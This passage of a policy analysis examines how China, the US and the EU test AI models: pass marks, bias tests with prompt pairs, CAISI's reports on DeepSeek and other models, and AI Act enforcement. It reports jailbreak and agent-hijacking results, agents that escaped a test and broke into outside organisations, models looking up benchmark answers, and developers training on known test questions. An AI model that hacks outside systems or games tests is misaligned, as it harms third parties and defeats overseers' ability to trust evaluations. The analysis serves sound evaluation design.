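### What a single mark can hide

Because all 31 risks count towards one rate, a model can fail completely on one of them and still pass. In the smallest permitted bank, as few as 50 of the 2,000 questions could be about terrorism or extremism. A model that gave prohibited answers to all 50, and to no others, would have a violation rate of 2.5 percent and pass easily. Infringing copyright on all 20 intellectual property questions would add only one percentage point.

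The test for refusing too much has the same weakness. A bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on each required topic. A model that refused all 20 questions about China's political system, but no others, would refuse an average of 12 in a sample of 300 and would stay within the limit of 15 in about 95 percent of samples. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reported in 2024 that some companies blocked all content about President Xi Jinping. This weakness may help explain how they could do so despite the limit on refusals.

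### When the developer writes the questions

Under the 2024 rules, a provider can test its own service or hire an outside assessor. The executives who must sign an in-house report include the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legality assessments. The report can conclude that the service only partly meets the requirements, but the provider must then explain the shortfall.

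A provider that writes the questions knows all of them before the test. The 2025 standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, and it doesn't require the final test to use different questions. Suppose a model violates the standard on 400 of the 2,000 questions in a bank, or 20 percent. If its developer trains it to answer 250 of those 400 acceptably, its violation rate on the bank falls to 7.5 percent and it is almost certain to pass. But if the model has learned only those answers, it will still violate the standard on 20 percent of new questions.

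Providers must update their question banks at least once a month. Updates make memorisation harder only if the new questions are substantially different and the provider tests the model on them before using them in training. Larger banks also make memorisation harder. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, companies have to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline to answer. Those figures are far above the published minimums.

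Officials also test models, so a company's own results are not final. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would test models' answers about politics and Xi Jinping. One company said its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed later after some guesswork. A published pass mark does little to help developers predict the result if officials can also fail a model without explaining why.

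A commercial catalogue lists *GB/T 45654-2025* as a recommended standard, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far companies will follow such rules as they rush to build new models.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality in American contracts

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's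 outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Agencies received instructions for applying the order in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04. When an agency seeks to buy a model, it must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores
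- resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can also request information such as the system prompt, the types of output that the developer's filters block, and the results and methods of any bias tests. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. Agencies should make the requirements material to the contract, so that they can terminate it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

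The memorandum sets no pass mark and requires no test. Taken literally, the truth-seeking principle allows no errors, yet every language model sometimes gets facts wrong. An agency could therefore find almost any vendor in breach, or overlook errors by a vendor it prefers.

### Slanted answers and intentional slant

One way to test for slanted answers, mentioned in the memorandum, is to use pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, testers could ask a model to write a speech for a Republican candidate and then an otherwise identical request for a Democrat. If *b* is the number of pairs in which the model refuses only the Republican request, and *c* the number in which it refuses only the Democratic one, a standard test of the difference is:

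*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Suppose the model refuses only the Republican request 30 times and only the Democratic one 12 times in 200 pairs of requests. Then *z* is about 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap in refusal rates is 9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 15. An agency could conclude that the model treats the two parties differently in this test, but it would have no official limit to judge the gap against.

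The pairs also have to be fair, because a truthful model should treat two speeches differently if only one of them depends on a false claim. People from both parties should help write the prompts, and the graders should judge the quality of each speech without knowing the purpose of the test. Counting refusals alone would miss a model that writes a good speech for one candidate and a feeble one for the other.

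None of this proves what the developer intended, because a model can pick up an unintended slant from its training text, and a developer can try to create one and fail. Better evidence of intent would include the system prompt, the instructions for the people or models that rated answers during training, and internal messages about why the developer chose them. An agency can request some of this evidence under the memorandum, but it would probably need a lawsuit or a whistleblower to get the messages.

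Under *Teamsters*, courts can infer intentional discrimination from a gross statistical disparity, but that inference is weaker for a language model, because developers do not choose each answer as an employer chooses each new worker. A controlled comparison could strengthen it. If a slant disappears when testers remove one instruction from the system prompt, that instruction probably caused it, and its wording may show what the author wanted. Testers could also compare versions of the model from before and after a stage of training, if the developer gave them access.

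Even clear evidence that a developer deliberately changed its model can be ambiguous. A developer that finds its model favouring one party may train it to treat the other more favourably. The developer would call this a correction, while critics might say it encodes a political judgement. Paired tests from before and after the change would help an agency decide which description is right.

The exception for judgements that users can readily see makes proof even harder. A developer might be allowed to openly instruct a model to argue for a conservative or progressive position, but would not be allowed to put the same instruction in a hidden system prompt. An accuser therefore has to show both what the developer did and what users could see.

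### The complaint about Grok

*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a complaint to OMB about Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The complaint came from a coalition of civil society groups, of which Hickok is a member. The groups argued that buying or deploying Grok violates the executive order, citing, among other examples, answers that alleged a "white genocide" in South Africa and expressed scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. According to Hickok, as of late March 2026 the administration had taken no action and was still expanding its use of Grok.

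If the examples are genuine, they show that Grok has given seriously false answers, but not whether the version that agencies use gives such answers too, or whether anyone at xAI intended them. They are still a good reason for an agency to test its own version. For something as serious as Holocaust denial, a few confirmed answers from that version might justify suspending it, even if the agency doesn't know exactly how often it gives them.

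Hickok also criticises the memorandum for relying on vendors' own evaluations and benchmark scores, because companies can train their models to do well on popular tests. The required documents may also reveal little. For example, Hickok says the model card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias without giving meaningful detail about how xAI was reducing it, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not mention bias.

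xAI signed its 18-month contract in September 2025, before OMB issued the memorandum. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they extend a contract. Hickok objects that users' complaints usually go to the vendor and not to the government. The memorandum does require agencies to create their own process for staff to report violations.

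### What agencies have done since March 2026

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. That month, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). The clause would have let the government test a vendor's model at any time with its own benchmarks, without having to disclose them. If the government ended a contract because the vendor had violated the principles, the vendor would also have had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs.

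Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also means a vendor can't check whether the test was fair. GSA's revised June draft reduced this problem. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a vendor would have to pay those costs only if it had failed to fix a violation after specific written notice, and the government would have to disclose enough for the vendor to understand the finding. GSA also removed "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma.

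In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause that forbids a model to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. That wording covers slanted answers even if nobody intended them, so it is closer to a rule about a model's disposition than OMB's ban on intentional encoding is. A separate part of the clause bars intentional partisan framing.

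Vendors to the Energy Department must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and check every year that the model still complies. If the department finds a material violation, it must give the vendor a chance to fix it before withholding payment or ending the contract. The clause sets no numerical threshold for "systematically", so a vendor with a 9-point gap between the parties could not tell whether it was in breach. The clause does not yet apply to contracts for outside organisations to manage and operate the department's facilities.

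Companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of GSA's revised draft, including the neutrality principles (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will, 2026). GSA then issued a clause at the start of October, before completing formal rulemaking (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives October 19 as the effective date and notes that the clause includes some changes industry groups had requested. Some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (*‘Hallelujah’*, Will, 2026).

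### Whether to set a number

With a fixed number, developers know in advance what they have to achieve and can run the same test before offering a model for sale. A fixed number also makes it easier to detect when an agency treats developers unequally. If the limit on the gap between the parties were 5 points, an agency would find it hard to excuse a 12-point gap in a model it liked while punishing a rival model for a 6-point gap.

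But a score can look more precise than it is, because it depends on how hard the questions are and what the testers consider safe. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that a lab at Fudan University in Shanghai gave ByteDance's chatbot a safety compliance rate of 66.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o a rate of 7.1 percent. Both are far below 90 percent, but the lab's questions may have been much harder than those in a company's own question bank. US officials, who have tested Chinese models for political slant, might also mark down the same answers that earn a Chinese developer a pass.

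Grading errors can matter as much as the choice of questions. If the software in the Chinese test had the same error rates as the grader of scientific reviews described earlier, it would report a rate of about 9.9 percent for a model whose true rate is 8 percent. That model's chance of passing would fall from 99 percent to about 56 percent.

An open standard lets agencies consider how serious a violation is and what they will use the model for. OMB gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than political neutrality. A numerical standard could make similar distinctions by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm. Ruling out a violation rate of 1 percent or more takes 299 questions with no violations. Doing this for all 31 risks in the Chinese standard would take 9,269 questions, which is fewer than companies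 reportedly prepare already.

American agencies should publish their definition of slant, the grading rules, the sample size and the limit on slanted outputs, but keep the questions secret until after the test. They should then show the vendor the questions its model failed and use new ones for the retest. The ban on intentional slant does not need a numerical limit, because a hidden instruction to favour one party would be strong evidence of intent even if the model rarely followed it.

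## How public bodies test a named model and hear its developer

Governments also test models they don't plan to buy, and name the models when they publish the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, did this with three Chinese models in September 2025. CAISI is not a regulator and did not have to hear the developer first. The European Union's AI Act gives developers a right to be heard, but officials have only begun to use the procedure.

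### Three DeepSeek models against four American ones

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. Most measured skills such as programming, but three of the main findings concern unwanted behaviour.

In the hijacking test, models worked as agents in a simulation while an attacker tried to divert them with malicious instructions. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, was on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. In the jailbreaking test, CAISI made openly malicious requests with a common technique for getting past refusals. R1-0528 answered 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate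 and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), that result comes from a set of politically sensitive questions.

CAISI's public summary gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these results. This hardly matters for the jailbreaking test, because even with only 30 requests on each side, a gap between 94 and 8 percent would be more than six standard deviations. It matters more for the political narratives, because a ratio of four could mean 80 percent against 20, which chance could not plausibly explain with 100 questions on each side, or 4 percent against 1, which it easily could.

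*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloaded models itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek could have objected to the comparison because its service might have refused more requests. The result is still a fair measure for anyone who downloads the model and runs it without extra filters. The best comparator for that use is gpt-oss, the only American model in the test that people can also download, but an average across American models hides its result.

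The test of political narratives looked for only one government's claims, so it could not show whether American models repeat their own government's claims. CAISI's role is also awkward because its duties include helping to advance American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying they showed "American AI dominates". The researchers, however, called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

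In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford objected that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spying in DeepSeek's models. This is a good answer to people who claimed online that the models were compromised, but CAISI's main findings do not include that claim, and a model can be easy to hijack even if nobody sabotaged it.

CAISI's summary includes no response from DeepSeek and does not mention asking for one. A chance to comment would have been useful even if CAISI doubted DeepSeek's good faith. A developer is well placed to notice that testers have used the wrong settings, and DeepSeek could have disputed CAISI's judgement that particular narratives were inaccurate.

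### Whether other testers agree

Anyone can still download the versions that CAISI tested, so outside teams can test the same models, but they cannot repeat the private benchmarks exactly. The independent tests so far used other prompts, which makes them weaker checks on CAISI's figures than exact repeats would be, but better evidence of a general tendency.

Fortune (2025) reported that R1 failed to block any of 50 common jailbreak prompts in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate starts at about 93 percent. R1 is older than R1-0528, so the test does not confirm the 94 percent figure, but it makes it unlikely that the figure was a fluke caused by CAISI's choice of requests.

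The Central European Institute of Asian Studies, a think tank, asked models about politics and human rights in other countries. Its *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that DeepSeek switched to Chinese official messaging in about one in four answers on sensitive topics, and Moonshot AI's Kimi in about one in three. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, covers models from ten companies linked to China and concludes that using them increases people's exposure to official narratives. Both studies support the direction of CAISI's finding on political narratives, but not its ratio of four.

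Language makes a large difference to the results. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English (CAISI). The institute found official framing inserted in 24 percent of answers in English and more than twice that share in another language. The English figures are far apart partly because CAISI counted talking points and the institute counted answers. CAISI also warned readers not to compare its Kimi scores with those in its DeepSeek report, because it had since enlarged its set of questions.

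### How CAISI's later reports improved

CAISI has since taken more steps to protect developers from its own mistakes. Before testing DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's self-reported scores to check that it was running the model properly (CAISI). For a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, it reproduced the reported scores on two benchmarks. It also used Z.ai's preferred prompt for the mathematics tests, since scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

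CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked the model, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. However, it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models. These mixed findings make it less likely that CAISI designed the tests only to embarrass Chinese developers. The report quotes Z.ai's claims about the model's skills beside CAISI's results, but this is not the same as letting Z.ai reply to a draft.

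For the hijacking test, CAISI chose the best attack for each model using one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. Using the same set for both tends to overstate the success rate. Suppose 30 jailbreaks each work on 10 percent of requests, and a tester tries them all on the same 30 requests. If the results are independent, the most successful jailbreak will typically work on about 7 of the 30, or 23 percent. For malicious hacking, CAISI used 30 requests and reported results for the most effective of 30 jailbreaks. The report does not mention a separate set of requests for choosing that jailbreak, so those rates may be too high for every model.

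The American models ran with their developers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. CAISI explains that this matches how people would use each model, and warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. A finding should therefore specify the downloaded version of GLM-5.2, since the service may behave better.

Governments can also test together. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported results with 95 percent confidence intervals in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A second government makes national bias less likely, but a joint test is still only one test. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the overall scores as 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models. The testers did not name those models, so Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot,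 could hardly check the comparison.

### What the AI Act lets officials demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The following articles set out the enforcement procedure.

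| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission may request documents and information |
| 92 | The AI Office may evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and may demand access to it |
| 93 | The Commission may order a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 94 | Developers have the procedural rights that EU product-safety law gives to manufacturers |
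| 101 | The Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can start an evaluation only if the information it has requested is incomplete or a panel of scientists has alerted it to systemic risks. It can then ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information can be fined even if its model has done nothing wrong.

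Under the product-safety rules that Article 94 adopts, an order must state its exact grounds and how the developer can challenge it. Officials must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before they issue the order, although they can act first in an emergency. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer and hear the developer's answer. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the developer the right to see the file, with exceptions for confidential information and business secrets. Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt more detailed procedural rules.

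The Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine, so an independent appeal is especially important. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Testing that many companies' models would be difficult for the office's 40 AI safety staff (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

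In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agent had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems during the cybersecurity exercises described earlier. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient and had asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

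*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has therefore made no finding against OpenAI or Anthropic.

The companies could argue that the Act doesn't apply. It excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters seem to have meant planned trials, not an exercise that reached real companies by mistake. Stanciuc's report also describes a different theory, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

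Under that theory, the Commission would have to show that the developer's assessment was inadequate, but not how often the models attack outsiders. A single break-in does not prove inadequacy, because a careful assessment can miss a rare failure. Records of what the developer had tested and which warnings it had seen would be better evidence. The Commission would need evidence about rates if it also claimed that a model tends to break into other people's systems.

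In August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI then had four months to start meeting extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

### How much testing a regulator may require

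EU law requires regulators to act proportionately. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) explains what this means for testing. A required test must be suitable, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim with at least a minimum level of effectiveness. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive test would be equally effective. It must also be balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougán and colleagues point out that regulators have no established method for deciding when a test meets these conditions.

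Sample-size calculations could help a regulator decide how many prompts to test. By the rule of three, ruling out a violation rate of one in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 prompts without a violation. A test of 300 prompts would cost less but could not rule out a rate that low. If the regulator only needs to rule out a rate of 1 percent, about 300 prompts would be enough and demanding 30,000 would be unnecessary.

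Whether it is reasonable to require 30,000 prompts depends on who has to check the results and how much harm the behaviour could do. Software can check for copied text at almost no cost. If people had to spend ten minutes reading each record of an agent's work, the test would take 5,000 hours. That might be reasonable for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be excessive for one that occasionally gives a slanted answer.

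The necessity condition also limits what a regulator should ask to see. If sending prompts through an API can answer the question, the regulator does not need the source code. It could begin with a few hundred prompts and require more only if violations appear. However, it should decide in advance when to expand the test and when to stop. Otherwise, it could keep testing until it got the result it wanted.

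### Giving the developer the failed prompts

Before publishing an adverse finding, a regulator should give the developer the prompts, outputs, grading rules and any other details a second team would need to repeat the test. The developer could then use its right to reply to look for mistakes in the settings or argue that some outputs were not violations, which would be hard to do from a percentage alone.

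Ten working days could be enough for a developer to rerun the tests and check the grades, if it prepares in advance. Rerunning 5,000 short prompts takes little time. If two readers check each output and each spends two minutes on it, checking the grades takes about 333 hours in total, or about 33 hours each for a team of ten. A small company might need longer, as might any developer that had to repeat long agent tasks. When a model is causing serious harm, the regulator should be able to restrict it first and hear the developer immediately afterwards.

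Some prompts should not be published. CAISI keeps its biology questions private, and publishing them might help someone who wants to do harm. That risk is a reason to show them to the developer in confidence rather than withhold them altogether.

When a finding has serious consequences, the regulator should also pay an independent team to repeat the test with new prompts and a different grader. Experts appointed by the AI Office under Article 92 could do this. A second test would cost little compared with a fine of up to 3 percent of a large company's turnover. For a report that only advises buyers, that expense would be harder to justify, and publishing the developer's reply beside the finding may be enough.

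### Holding back half of the test

Once a developer has the failed prompts, it can train its model on them, as a Chinese provider can with its own question bank. The regulator can detect this by writing more prompts than it discloses. For example, it could write 1,000 prompts, split them randomly in half, and run both halves. It would base the finding on the first half, which the developer may inspect, and keep the second half secret until it tests the repaired model.

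Suppose the model breaks the rule on 10 percent of the prompts in each half. After the developer announces a fix, the rate is 1 percent on the disclosed prompts and 9 percent on the secret ones. With 500 prompts in each half, chance would almost never produce such a difference, and because the regulator split the prompts at random, the secret half is unlikely to be much harder. The developer has evidently fixed the model's responses to the disclosed prompts without fixing the behaviour in general.

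This arrangement also avoids punishing a developer on secret evidence, because the original finding uses only prompts the developer has seen. However, using half the prompts makes the estimate less precise. At a rate of 10 percent, the margin of error is about 2.6 points with 500 prompts, compared with 1.9 points with all 1,000. If the regulator later relies on the secret half to reject the fix, it should disclose those prompts too and write new ones for the next test.

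CAISI's work shows why it is useful to keep test tasks secret. It found that models sometimes solved public hacking puzzles by looking up the answers online, including three instances with GPT-5 on a 40-puzzle benchmark (CAISI). GLM-5.2 scored about 12 points below Claude Opus 4.8 on a public programming benchmark but 19 points below it on CAISI's private one. The wider gap is what one would expect if GLM-5.2 had learned the public tasks, but it does not prove this, because the private tasks were different and harder.

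Secret prompts do not stay secret if the regulator sends them through the developer's API, because the developer can log them. When CAISI tested Chinese models, it avoided this problem by running them on its own servers. For models that cannot be downloaded, the AI Office could use its powers to require access that leaves no logs with the developer, or have independent experts run the model on isolated machines. Reusing the same secret prompts also weakens the test, because a developer that learns its model's score after each attempt can keep the changes that raised it.

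### Customers who may not test what they buy

Independent tests by customers would be a useful check on both developers and regulators, but some contracts forbid them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI startup that offered a prominent law school a licence prohibiting the school from conducting any "test or review" of the product. The startup removed the restrictions after last-minute negotiations, which suggests the clause may have been standard wording that few customers notice. Restrictions on benchmarking are common in the developers' terms that Abraham and Bucknall examined.

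Ho and colleagues point out that a US federal agency could not properly accept such a clause for a high-stakes use, because White House policy requires agencies to keep the ability to test the AI tools they buy. Private buyers have no such protection and must bargain for the right to test. A company that accepts the clause may be unable to check whether its hiring software disfavours older applicants, even though it could be liable if the software does.

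Developers have some legitimate reasons to limit testing. Heavy automated testing can overload a service, and a rival could use a supposed test to copy a model. A contract can deal with these problems by capping the number of requests and forbidding customers to train competing models on the answers, without stopping them from measuring errors or publishing the results. If a developer's terms prevent customers from trying to repeat an adverse finding, regulators could disregard the developer's complaint that nobody has independently done so.
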